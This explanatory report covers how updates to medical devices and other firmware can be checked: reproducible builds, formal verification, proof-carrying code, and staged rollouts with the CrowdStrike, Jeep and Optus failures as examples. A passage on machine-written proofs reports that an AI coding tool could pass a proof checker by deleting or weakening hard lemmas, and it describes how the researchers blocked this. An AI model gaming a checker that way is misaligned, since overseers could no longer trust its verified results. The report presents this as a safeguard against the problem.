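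The investigator needs the compiler's source code, a serious obstacle for device makers that buy a closed compiler for their controller. A suitable second compiler may also be hard to find. Reproducible Builds reports that Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can start from readable source code in any standard shell, the program that runs typed commands. Several independent groups have written shells, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one to be sure of evading this test.

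### Compilers built up from a tiny seed

Developers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler. In a bootstrappable build, they start from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. This seed builds a simple assembler, a tool that turns basic written instructions into machine code. The simple assembler builds a better one, and further steps lead to a modern C compiler. People can read the source code for each step. Malka reports that the developers of Guix, another edition of Linux, have reduced the seed to 357 bytes.

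The seed still runs on a processor and usually an operating system that nobody has rebuilt in this way. The early steps can also force developers to accept weaker inputs. NixOS needs XZ near the start to unpack the source code of other programs. It does not yet have the tools to build XZ from the repository, so it uses the ready-made release archive, which is how the malicious version got into NixOS.

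Malka considers an attack like Thompson's extremely complex to carry out. A device maker whose firmware is not yet reproducible would gain more from making it reproducible first, which both of these methods require anyway.

### When the source code is secret

Most makers of pumps, cars and industrial controllers do not publish their source code, so volunteers cannot rebuild the software. A regulator or a large customer could do so under a confidentiality agreement. So could an escrow agent, a neutral company that keeps a copy of the source code in case the maker goes out of business. The rebuilder would need the source code, every dependency, the compiler and the build settings. The rebuilder would only have to publish the hash of the result and whether it matched the maker's file.

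Britain tried something similar with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Engineers at a dedicated centre in Banbury examined the company's secret source code under government oversight. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not yet be confident that British networks were running the code the engineers had examined, because the centre could not reproduce the programs from it. Access to the source code was of limited use without a reproducible build. But commercial software can be made reproducible, and Dietrich and White cite a report by Shi and colleagues on verifiable builds of large commercial systems.

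A maker that keeps its source code secret could build its software on secure hardware. According to Reproducible Builds, Kettle, which builds software inside an encrypted virtual machine, can receive source code over an encrypted connection, so the company that runs the machine never sees the code.

Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have tested a purely mathematical method. They run the compiler inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof that this compiler turned a particular piece of source code into a particular program. Such proofs can in principle keep their inputs secret, so a manufacturer might one day prove where its firmware came from without disclosing the source code or having anyone rebuild the program.

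A pump or a controller may stay in service for 15 years, so whoever rebuilds its software has to be able to do it again years later. In a study that Reproducible Builds summarises, Denise Nanni, Julien Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps, published between 2018 and 2026, that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical to the original, so 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. An escrow agent should therefore store copies of the dependencies and the compiler rather than links, which may stop working, and do a trial rebuild while the maker's engineers are still there to help.

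## What can formal verification guarantee about a changed program?

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. It deals with what the code does, whereas rebuilding a pump's firmware cannot reveal a mistake in the source code, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it.

A specification is an exact statement of what the program must do, written in a language with fixed rules. A proof is a series of steps from the program's text to that statement, each following from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A proof checker is a program that rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every possible input.

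The guarantee still depends on things that nobody has proved, including the specification, the checker, and the mathematical description of how the programming language and the processor behave. Engineers call these the trusted computing base and try to keep them few and small, because an error in any of them can make the proof worthless.

### A total that wraps round

Suppose version 5.3 of the pump's firmware adds a limit on the total dose. A nurse enters a rate in micrograms per minute and a duration in minutes. The new code multiplies the two and refuses the order if the total is above 10,000 micrograms. The code stores the total in 16 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535. If the total is larger, the processor drops the extra bits, which amounts to subtracting 65,536 until the remainder fits.

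An order for 700 micrograms a minute over 100 minutes comes to 70,000 micrograms, seven times the limit of 10,000. The pump calculates 70,000 − 65,536 = 4,464, which is below the limit, and starts the infusion.

A tester would naturally try orders near the limit, and the pump correctly accepts 100 × 100 and refuses 101 × 100. The tester may also try a much larger order, such as 700 × 90, which the pump correctly refuses because 63,000 still fits in 16 bits. No test with a true total below 65,536 can reveal the error. At 700 micrograms a minute, the pump wrongly accepts every duration from 94 to 107 minutes but refuses 93 and 108.

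An engineer can find such an order with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The engineer specifies a rate and a duration whose true product is above 10,000 but whose product's last 16 bits represent 10,000 or less. The solver treats the two inputs as 32 unknown bits and the multiplication as a network of simple logical operations on them. It sets one bit, works out what follows for the others, and continues until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records which settings caused it and skips every other attempt that contains them, which rules out large groups of inputs at once. The solver would return 700 and 100, or another pair that exposes the same error.

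The programmer can correct this by keeping the total in a 32-bit number, but has to widen the rate and the duration before multiplying them. If the programmer enlarges only the variable that stores the result, a 16-bit controller will still multiply in 16 bits and lose the extra bits before storing the result. A second run of the solver would expose this error.

The proof of the corrected version is short. Neither input can exceed 65,535, so the total can't exceed 65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225. A 32-bit number wraps only at 4,294,967,296. The calculated total is therefore always correct, and so is the comparison with 10,000. The solver proves the same result by showing that no pair of inputs meets the engineer's conditions.

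If the program has only two 16-bit inputs, a computer could also try all 4.3 billion pairs in about 72 minutes, at a million pairs a second. Adding a third 16-bit input, such as the drug's concentration, would increase this to nearly nine years.

### Proving that only the intended behaviour changed

After an edit, the old proof no longer covers the program, and the maker has to run the checker again. Many proof steps will still pass, but the checker stops at those that depended on the altered code, and someone has to repair them. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes this process for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can do. Whenever a developer commits a change, an automatic system re-checks all the proofs and lists the parts that need new work.

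Most device makers have no complete specification to prove a program against. Regression verification uses the old version as the specification for the new one, so the maker only has to prove that both versions give the same results except where it intended a difference. For the corrected dose check, the maker would prove that both versions give the same answer to every order with a true total below 65,536, and that the new version refuses every larger order. A solver then looks for an exception. If the programmer had mistyped the limit as 1,000 in the new version, the solver could return an order of 50 × 100, which the old version accepts and the new one refuses.

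Regression verification can expose malicious code that a trial would miss. For example, malicious code set to activate next June does nothing during a trial in March, but a solver can find what it would do in June if the engineer includes the date among the inputs to the proof. The same applies to code that runs only on pumps with certain serial numbers.

Regression verification cannot reveal an error or backdoor that both versions share. An attacker who can edit the description of the intended difference can make it broad enough to cover a malicious change. On large programs the solver may run out of time, especially if the two versions organise their loops or data differently. Engineers then have to work out by hand how the versions correspond, or settle for comparing them over a limited number of steps.

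### From source code to machine code

A proof about source code applies to the program running on the pump only if the compiler translated the code correctly. One solution is to verify the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies.

Researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, builds each one with several compilers and compares the results. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code from a valid program. The errors they found in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, were in parts that its proof did not cover. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no wrong code from its verified parts.

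Translation validation instead checks each program the compiler produces, without verifying the compiler itself. A tool converts both the source code and the finished machine code into mathematical descriptions, then uses solvers to prove that the two behave alike. Klein and colleagues put the effort of building this for seL4 at about two person-years. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that develops the kernel, lists translation validation for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. On those processors, the check would fail if a compiler mistake or a backdoor like Thompson's changed the kernel's behaviour.

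In principle, translation validation could also expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds's Orion software. The official source code was clean, so the backdoor would have shown up as machine code with no match in the source. The build would not have needed to be reproducible, since the check compares behaviour rather than bits. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and Orion is far larger. Translation validation also relies on parts that must themselves be trusted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that two of its solvers do not provide the same level of assurance as Isabelle, the proof checker for the rest of the kernel.

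### An update that carries its own proof

In all these methods the maker checks the proof, and the pump has to take the maker's word for it. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 1996, moves the check into the device. For the pump it would work like this:

1. The maker builds a safety rule and a small proof checker into every pump.
2. With each update, the maker sends a proof that the new machine code obeys the rule.
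3. The pump works out from the code itself exactly what the proof has to show.
4. The pump runs the checker and installs the update only if the proof passes.

Finding a proof may take a powerful computer days, but checking one is routine. If an attacker alters the code, the old proof will usually no longer fit, and any new proof that passes the check shows that the altered code also obeys the rule. Even someone with the maker's signing key could not install a program that breaks the rule.

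Early work on proof-carrying code mostly checked that a program does not read or write memory outside its own area. A pump program can pass that check and still deliver a fatal dose. The maker could add a limit on the total dose, but a program that never delivers the drug would satisfy it. The pump therefore still needs a signature to show who sent the update. The rules and the checker also need strong protection, because an attacker who replaced them could install an update without proving it safe.

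Mobile phones that ran Java programs in the 2000s used a simpler, related method. The developer's tools attached notes to each program about the types of data it handled, and the phone checked them in a single pass. Small devices can therefore do this kind of check, though a proof about doses would be much longer.

### The cost of proving seL4

The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, completed their first full proof in July 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), according to Trustworthy Systems. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was itself 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues estimate that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove, including nine for general tools and methods. They expected that a team repeating the work for a new kernel could complete the proof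 in six person-years. The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that testing had found.

The proofs have since grown to nearly a million lines. But the ratio of proof lines to code lines is a poor way to compare projects, because some prove much more about their code than others. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) criticises a published table that compared systems this way. In the table, seL4 had a ratio of 20 to 1, and newer systems seemed three or four times as efficient.

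For updates, the effort of re-proving a program after a change matters more than the effort of the first proof. In the seL4 team's records, including those that Klein and colleagues report, re-proving took anywhere from days to years.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to verify it |
|---|---|
| A small local optimisation that took a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A new call that combines existing ones, also a day's work | Less than a week |
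| A faster path for common messages | 5 person-months |
| A new way of scheduling programs | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions for replies, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts and memory management | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The effort needed to re-verify a program after a change depends more on how many other parts of the program rely on what was altered than on the length of the change. Adding single-use permissions broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

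A hospital might accept waiting three days for the proof of a corrected dose limit, but not a year. In an emergency, the maker could release a tested fix and prove it correct later, but patients would have the fix without the guarantee until then. The seL4 team normally keeps a change out of the main version until it has agreed with the verification team on how to prove the change correct. As a result, verified code can lag behind unverified code. In 2014, the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, while the best unverified version took 188.

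A proof also applies only to particular hardware and settings. seL4 (2025) reports that the verified share of the kernel's Arm platforms rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that developers added one new platform without help from proof specialists. The team is still working on the proof for multicore processors.

### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified programs that coordinate work across several computers. They found 16, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. In a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) points out that they found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. The bugs were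 in the specifications, the supporting tools, and the unverified code that connected each program to its operating system.

A specification can leave out a necessary requirement. MIT's course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of requiring a system to carry out each request at most once. If a network loses the reply to a request, the sender will usually repeat it. A pump whose specification lacked the at-most-once rule could give a patient the same bolus twice, and its proof would still be valid.

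Verified cryptographic software has drawn a more heated argument in 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another, an overflow like the one in the pump, led a library to reuse a number that it must use only once. Two more were in the code that checks signatures made with ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme that some devices may use for their updates.

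Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, disputes this, citing two errors in the formal specification and one in a proof that Cryspen had described as complete. The disagreement over the specification is partly about what counts as a bug, since code that follows a wrong specification still has a valid proof. A faulty proof is more serious. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the company had counted 16 vulnerabilities in six projects by April, with causes that included false proofs and unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and a contradictory one can let someone prove anything.

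The two companies are in open conflict, so neither is a neutral judge. But Bhargavan (2026), writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says the company has begun revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. Buyers need that precision because a product labelled "formally verified" may have only part of its code verified.

Cryspen's method also relies on Hax, a tool that translates Rust programs into F*, a language for proofs. The proof is about the translation, so if the translation differs from the original program, the proof may be correct but not apply to the code that runs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) includes a proof-of-concept exploit, and its subtitle refers to passing off insecure code as verified. A programmer who wanted to hide malicious code could look for the same kind of gap between a program and what has been proved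 about it.

### Hardware and timing

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as documented, that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory. Radiation can break the assumption about hardware by flipping bits in memory, as Airbus suspected after an A320's sudden descent in 2025, and a proof about the program cannot rule that out.

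Most proofs also cover what a program calculates but not how long it takes. The first timing analysis of seL4 found that the kernel could take about a second to respond to an interrupt, a signal that needs immediate attention. Klein and colleagues later brought the safe estimate down to 481 microseconds, partly through the new scheduling method that took nine person-months to verify. An update can pass regression verification by producing the same results as the old version and still be slower. A one-second delay may be harmless in a pump alarm but is too long for a car's airbag, which has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second.

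Timing can leak secrets too. If a program takes longer when part of a key is a 1, another program on the same processor may be able to work out the key. seL4 (2026) reports progress on proving that the kernel prevents such leaks, but the work is unfinished. The group is also redoing the analysis of response times for a newer 64-bit version.

### Proofs written by machines

People wrote the original seL4 proof by hand, but language models can now write many such proofs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the best earlier result on seL4 was 27% of 340 selected theorems proved. Their own model, small enough for a company to run on its own computers, proved 52% of a different set of 660. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on another seL4 test for a language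 model combined with Isabelle's search tools.

General-purpose models have since gone further on other software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (small theorems) in the core of Iris, a framework for proving the correctness of programs that run several tasks at once. They kept the lemmas' statements and had Claude Code, a programming tool running the model Claude Opus 4.7, write new proofs without access to the internet or the project's history. The proof checker Coq checked every attempt. If one failed, the tool received the error message and could try again, up to 30 times.

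Claude Code proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours, 79% of them on the first attempt. Human experts can take hours or days to prove a single difficult lemma in Iris. Claude Code also proved 217 lemmas about standard parts of the Rust language and 72 that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof system.

The Iris experiment doesn't show that a machine could have done all the work on seL4, because people had already found the right lemmas and put them in a useful order. In the longest stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes something closer to a complete task, in which Claude Code developed a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler from scratch. The researchers gave general guidance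 and sometimes explained the reasoning in ordinary language, but wrote none of the proof.

Models can also write a program and its proof together. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model did this for 76% of 157 specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 31% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Device makers are more likely to use Rust than Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on an easier test, filling in missing hints in existing Dafny programs, rose from about 68% to 89%. The models in both tests date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

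If these results carry over to device firmware, they could remove much of the delay that makes verified updates impractical. A manufacturer that can re-prove a program overnight can release a fix quickly without skipping the proof.

The maker also doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. The checker applies the same rules to every step, whether the author was a mathematician, a language model or an attacker. Jia Tan could have contributed a proof to XZ Utils without endangering anyone, as long as somebody else controlled the statement being proved and the checker.

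Kan and colleagues warn that a tool with permission to edit the whole file can pass the checker by deleting a difficult lemma or replacing it with a weaker one. Their system therefore confirms that every original statement is still present and unaltered, and it blocks commands that skip a proof or assume the result as an axiom.

### Who may change the specification

The specification for the pump's dose check could be a single sentence: "The pump must refuse every order with a true total above 10,000 micrograms." The faulty 16-bit program does not meet it. If someone adds "if that total is below 65,536", the faulty program meets the new specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. An attacker could make this edit maliciously, or a programmer could make it innocently to get a difficult proof to pass.

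The maker should therefore handle changes to the specification separately from changes to the code. It could keep the specification in its own file, require approval from both a pharmacist and an engineer, and set the signing computer to reject a proof if the specification's hash differs from the approved one. If both reviewers mistakenly approve a limit in milligrams instead of micrograms, the proof will guarantee the wrong limit.

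Long specifications are harder to review than a single sentence, and seL4's had about 4,900 lines in 2009. Its developers check it by proving simpler statements about it, such as that no program can change another's data without permission. That proof took 7.4 person-months, which Klein and colleagues estimate is about a tenth of the effort of proving the same thing directly from the source code. A pump maker with a long specification could prove from it that no single order delivers more than 10,000 micrograms. Anyone who added the exception for large totals would break that proof, and to make it work again they would have to change the 10,000-microgram rule, which is short enough for a pharmacist to read.

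## How well does a staged rollout catch a bad update?

A proof covers only the properties that somebody specified, and most device software has no proof at all. Makers therefore also watch how an update behaves in use. In a staged rollout, the maker sends the update to a small group of devices first and widens the group only if nothing goes wrong. This catches crude mistakes very well but often misses rare ones, and an attacker can defeat it altogether by waiting a few weeks to act.

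### From the test rig to the whole fleet

Suppose the pump maker has 50,000 pumps in hospitals and wants to send them all firmware 5.3, which adds the limit on the total dose. The rollout might go like this:

1. Engineers install the firmware on a test rig, a bench of pumps that deliver water into measuring cylinders while a computer enters thousands of orders.
2. The maker's own staff run it for a week on pumps that the company owns.
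3. The maker sends it to 100 hospital pumps. Engineers call such a group canaries, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.
4. If the canaries stay healthy for an agreed time, the maker widens the group to 3,000 pumps, then 15,000, then all of them.

At each stage the pumps send back health signals, such as counts of restarts, alarms and infusions that staff stopped early. The maker compares these with figures from the same days for pumps still on the old version. If the difference exceeds a preset limit, a server stops the rollout automatically. It should also stop the rollout if updated pumps stop sending signals, because a pump that has crashed may be unable to report it.

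Stopping protects only the pumps that have not yet received the update. The others need a repair or a rollback.

### The chance of missing a fault

Let p be the probability that a fault strikes any one device while the maker is watching. Each device escapes with probability 1 − p. If the devices fail independently of one another, the probability that all n devices in the group escape, so that the maker sees nothing wrong, is

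(1 − p)ⁿ

If each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the fault, no pump in a group of 100 will show it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). In a group of 3,000, that falls to about 5%.

| Devices the fault strikes during observation | Missed by 100 devices | Missed by 1,000 | Missed by 3,000 | Missed by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
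| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

As a rule of thumb, a group needs about 3/p devices to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, where p is the chance that any one device fails. For a fault that strikes one pump in 100,000, that means a group of 300,000, six times the maker's whole fleet.

The value of p depends on how long the maker monitors the pumps. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 pump-days, 100 pumps over 30 days are as good a test as 3,000 pumps in one day. This holds only for faults that appear at a steady rate. If a counter in the firmware overflows after 50 days of continuous running, 3,000 pumps will all pass a one-day trial, but a single pump left on for two months will fail. Some faults also don't occur independently across pumps. One that appears only when the hospital's network goes down will affect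 many pumps at once or none, so testing a thousand pumps on a network that stays up is no more likely to reveal it than testing one.

The value of p must also be the one for the first group, which may differ from the one for the whole fleet. Suppose a fault affects only pumps with an older type of battery, which make up 5% of the fleet, and causes one in 50 of those to fail. That is one pump in 1,000 across the fleet, so 3,000 pumps drawn at random would probably include about three failures. If the maker instead starts with its newest pumps because they are the easiest to reach, none of them will have the old battery, and the fault will not appear however many are updated.

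A staged rollout can warn the maker of a bad update only if the maker hears about the failures. If only one failure in ten produces a signal that reaches the maker, a fault that strikes one pump in 1,000 will be reported for only about one in 10,000, and the maker has a 74% chance of hearing of no failures in a group of 3,000. Ordinary problems can also hide a fault. If 15 pumps in a group of 3,000 restart unexpectedly in a normal week, three more restarts won't stand out, because the weekly number typically varies by about four by chance.

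If malicious code is set to activate after the rollout ends, p is zero, so the chance of missing it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 however large n is. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for only about two weeks. Code that selects targets by serial number could skip the first group, although the maker can make this harder by choosing a new group at random for each release. Malicious firmware could also send false health signals. Against an attacker willing to wait, a staged rollout helps only by giving people time to inspect the update.

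### CrowdStrike's content file

Part of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). The fault was accidental and did not result from an attack.

The file contained patterns that Falcon compares with the behaviour of programs on the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of pattern was defined with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for more than four months because every earlier file accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read a value there. On 19 July, one of two new patterns required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list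 of values and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested this feature, but its 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, and the program that checked files before release was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Four earlier releases, in March and April, had worked well on customers' machines. None of them used the 21st field, so they could not have triggered the fault, and their success was no evidence that a file using that field would work.

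CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the Falcon program. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes a rollout that began with its own staff, then went to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the pattern files, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code and had designed to respond to new attacks at "operational speed". For the July release, it relied on a stress test from March, the checking program and earlier successful releases. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that such files had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates.

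Even a tiny first group would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's Falcon update. A machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs, so each machine's chance of crashing while CrowdStrike watched was probably close to 100%. Even if that chance had been only 50%, a group of ten would have missed the fault about once in 1,000 rollouts.

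CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Repairs took far longer because some machines crashed on every restart before they could download the good file, and somebody had to delete the bad one by hand. By 24 July more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online, and by 29 July about 99% were, which is within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing pattern files in stages of their own. Each new pattern goes first to canary machines and then to successively larger groups, with a period of observation after each step, and customers can choose where and when to accept it. The company also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and it now tests every new pattern rather than only the first of each type. It announced the stages less than three weeks after the crash, too early to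 know how many faults they would catch. Evidence on how many faults staged rollouts catch is generally scarce, because faults that stop at the first hundred machines rarely make the news.

### The Jeep that lost power

In October 2025 an over-the-air update caused some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids to lose power while driving. The update changed the software in the car's wireless communications unit. Afterwards, messages between that unit and the hybrid drive's control processor could be incomplete, and the processor could then reset itself. The manufacturer, FCA US, recalled 24,238 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the company estimates that all of them had the defect and lists no warning that a driver would get beforehand.

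| Date in October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | FCA US receives the first reports that may relate to the fault |
| 14 | NHTSA calls about more than 200 complaints, and Canada's regulator emails about seven; FCA US opens an investigation |
| 15 | FCA US knows of no crashes or injuries |
| 16 | FCA US decides that a safety defect exists |
| 17 | FCA US files the recall report, with a temporary fix already in place |

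The company worked quickly once it began investigating, but it didn't begin until four days after the first reports. 10 October was the Friday before a US holiday weekend, which may explain part of the delay. Both regulators had also noticed owners discussing the problem in online forums.

By 15 October FCA US had 235 records that might concern the fault: 111 from customer assistance, 69 from the field and 55 from other service work. Compared with the number of recalled vehicles, they suggest a reporting rate of very roughly 1% in four days, although some may have come from the same owner and they cover all markets. At that rate, a first group of 300 cars would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one report in four days, and 1,000 cars would have produced about ten. The recall report does not show whether FCA US released the update in stages. If it did, the stages were too short,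 or nobody connected the early reports with the update.

The choice of what to monitor would have mattered as much as the size of the first group. FCA US had received no warranty claims about the fault, so a rollout monitored only through those claims would have continued. Testing the communications unit alone could have missed the fault, because the dangerous part happened in a different computer. Starting with petrol Wranglers could also have missed it, because they have no hybrid processor.

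FCA US stopped the loss of power by updating what it called the "backend policy" in its report, apparently changing the company's own systems rather than the cars. A permanent repair took longer. In an undated letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US said that the repair was not yet available and that the company would write again.

### Optus and the emergency calls

Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic, for Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, and had finished 15 without trouble. The sixteenth upgrade went wrong shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a commentary on the independent review that Optus commissioned from the business executive Kerry Schott. Engineers isolated the firewall without first rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls were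 rerouted automatically, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, were not.

The new software did not cause the failure. According to the fullest published summary of the Schott review, in TelSoc's *News and Events*, the engineers locked the network gateway on the first night and scheduled the upgrade itself for the next. None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating it, but an Optus engineer who had doubts about the procedure chose isolation "to err on the side of caution". The earlier successes therefore provided no evidence about the step that failed, just as CrowdStrike's had provided none about the 21st field.

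For almost 14 hours, people in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales had trouble reaching an ambulance, the police or the fire service. Of 605 emergency calls, 150 connected and 455 did not. Warnings began almost at once:

- The first emergency call failed at 00:18 and Nokia raised an incident ticket two minutes later, according to EFTM's *Optus grilled by senators over Triple Zero outage* (2025). Nokia's staff put the alarm down to the planned work.
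- About half an hour later, a second alarm led Optus to ask Nokia whether the work was the cause, but nobody investigated further.
- Checks after the work showed more calls failing, and the engineers missed it.
- From 10:13, five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero. The operators followed a script about immediate danger and passed none of the reports on.
- At 13:31 South Australia's ambulance service notified Optus, which then tested emergency calls for the first time. Service returned soon after 14:20.

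Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so the failures in some states did not stand out. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which runs the national centre that answers Triple Zero calls, saw nothing unusual in its systems, presumably because the blocked calls never reached them. A test call from each affected state after every step would have exposed the failure within minutes. Optus has since expanded automated call testing and set up a team to watch emergency calls constantly, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*.

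Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, while Chisholm, a senior official, put the number at three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Optus later reduced its own figure to two after advice from the police, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. No coroner has yet ruled on the deaths, and The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that investigations were still under way in September 2026. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to the Federal Court in July 2026 over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to connect emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000.

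Schott attributed the outage to at least ten mistakes, which she said could only come from a lack of care and discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the chosen procedure exactly as three colleagues had reviewed it, and that her review never explains why Nokia chose an old version without the diversion step. The objection is persuasive on the alarms. Schott found it "astounding" that staff blamed them on the upgrade, but upgrades normally set off alarms, and an engineer at midnight has little way to tell a harmless one from a real one. A better rule would stop the work automatically whenever an alarm concerns emergency calls, and resume it only after a successful test call.

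The Optus case also shows that a small group of machines can serve a large number of people. One firewall out of 18 was enough to block emergency calls across a large part of the country.

### Changes that nobody treats as updates

CrowdStrike skipped the staged rollout because it did not regard the file as code. At Optus, Nokia classed the change as urgent and as having no impact, which let the change avoid a deeper engineering review. Both changes were checked less carefully because they had been misclassified.

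Changing a single number can be just as dangerous. Before the outage, Optus had cut the timer that sets how long its network keeps trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, to help one model of phone that could not retry after a failed call. Other Australian networks use 150 to 600 seconds, and the Schott review found that the short setting was the main technical difference between Optus and the rest. It seems to have made the outage worse for emergency callers by making their phones less likely to switch to another company's network. Optus has returned the timer to 600 seconds.

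Telstra's outage of 8 July 2026 began with an even less visible change. The company used three time servers of the same type, in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix* reports that engineers had reconfigured the Melbourne server to take the date from its own GPS card and had not recorded the change. The card's week counter returned to zero after 1,024 weeks, a little under 20 years. The supplier had sent reminders about a fix in 2020 and 2022, but Telstra had judged the fix irrelevant because nothing used the card then.

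When staff replaced part of the server after a power fault, it restarted with a date in 2006. Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage* reports that the wrong date spread through the network, which rejected 40 to 50% of calls, and that the outage affected 8.8 million customers. CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage* reports that an outside review confirmed the cause in September.

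Telstra had in effect tried the new configuration on one server of three, and for weeks or months nothing went wrong. The fault was accidental, but its effects were delayed, as they would be if an attacker had set malicious code to trigger later. Although the change was limited to one server, the damage spread because the other machines trusted that server's date.

The infusion pump's drug library raises the same problem, because a mistyped limit can reach every pump in a hospital at once. Any file or setting that can change what a device does needs to go through the same rollout stages as its firmware, even if the stages are shorter. Parkview Health already does part of this by trying each library in a training system before sending it to its pumps.

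### Who goes first

A rollout to infusion pumps may not stop until a patient is injured. If a fault causes one pump in 1,000 to fail, a first group of 3,000 will have three failures on average, compared with 50 if all 50,000 pumps were updated at once.

Those three patients bear a risk for everyone else's benefit, usually without knowing it. Staging does not increase their risk, since each pump in the group would face the same one chance in 1,000 if every pump were updated at once. But it is unfair if the maker always starts with the same hospital because its staff are helpful or its network is convenient. That hospital's patients then face the risk of every new release, while patients elsewhere almost never do.

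Choosing the early group at random for each release would spread the risk and make the group representative. But some patients can survive a pump failure more easily than others. If a pump stops beside an intensive-care bed, a nurse may notice within a minute, while a patient at home may be asleep. A maker could therefore send each update first to a hundred closely supervised pumps, where crude faults would do the least harm, and then to 3,000 chosen at random, to look for rarer faults. It should still exclude patients who could not survive a short interruption, though it would then learn less about pumps like theirs.

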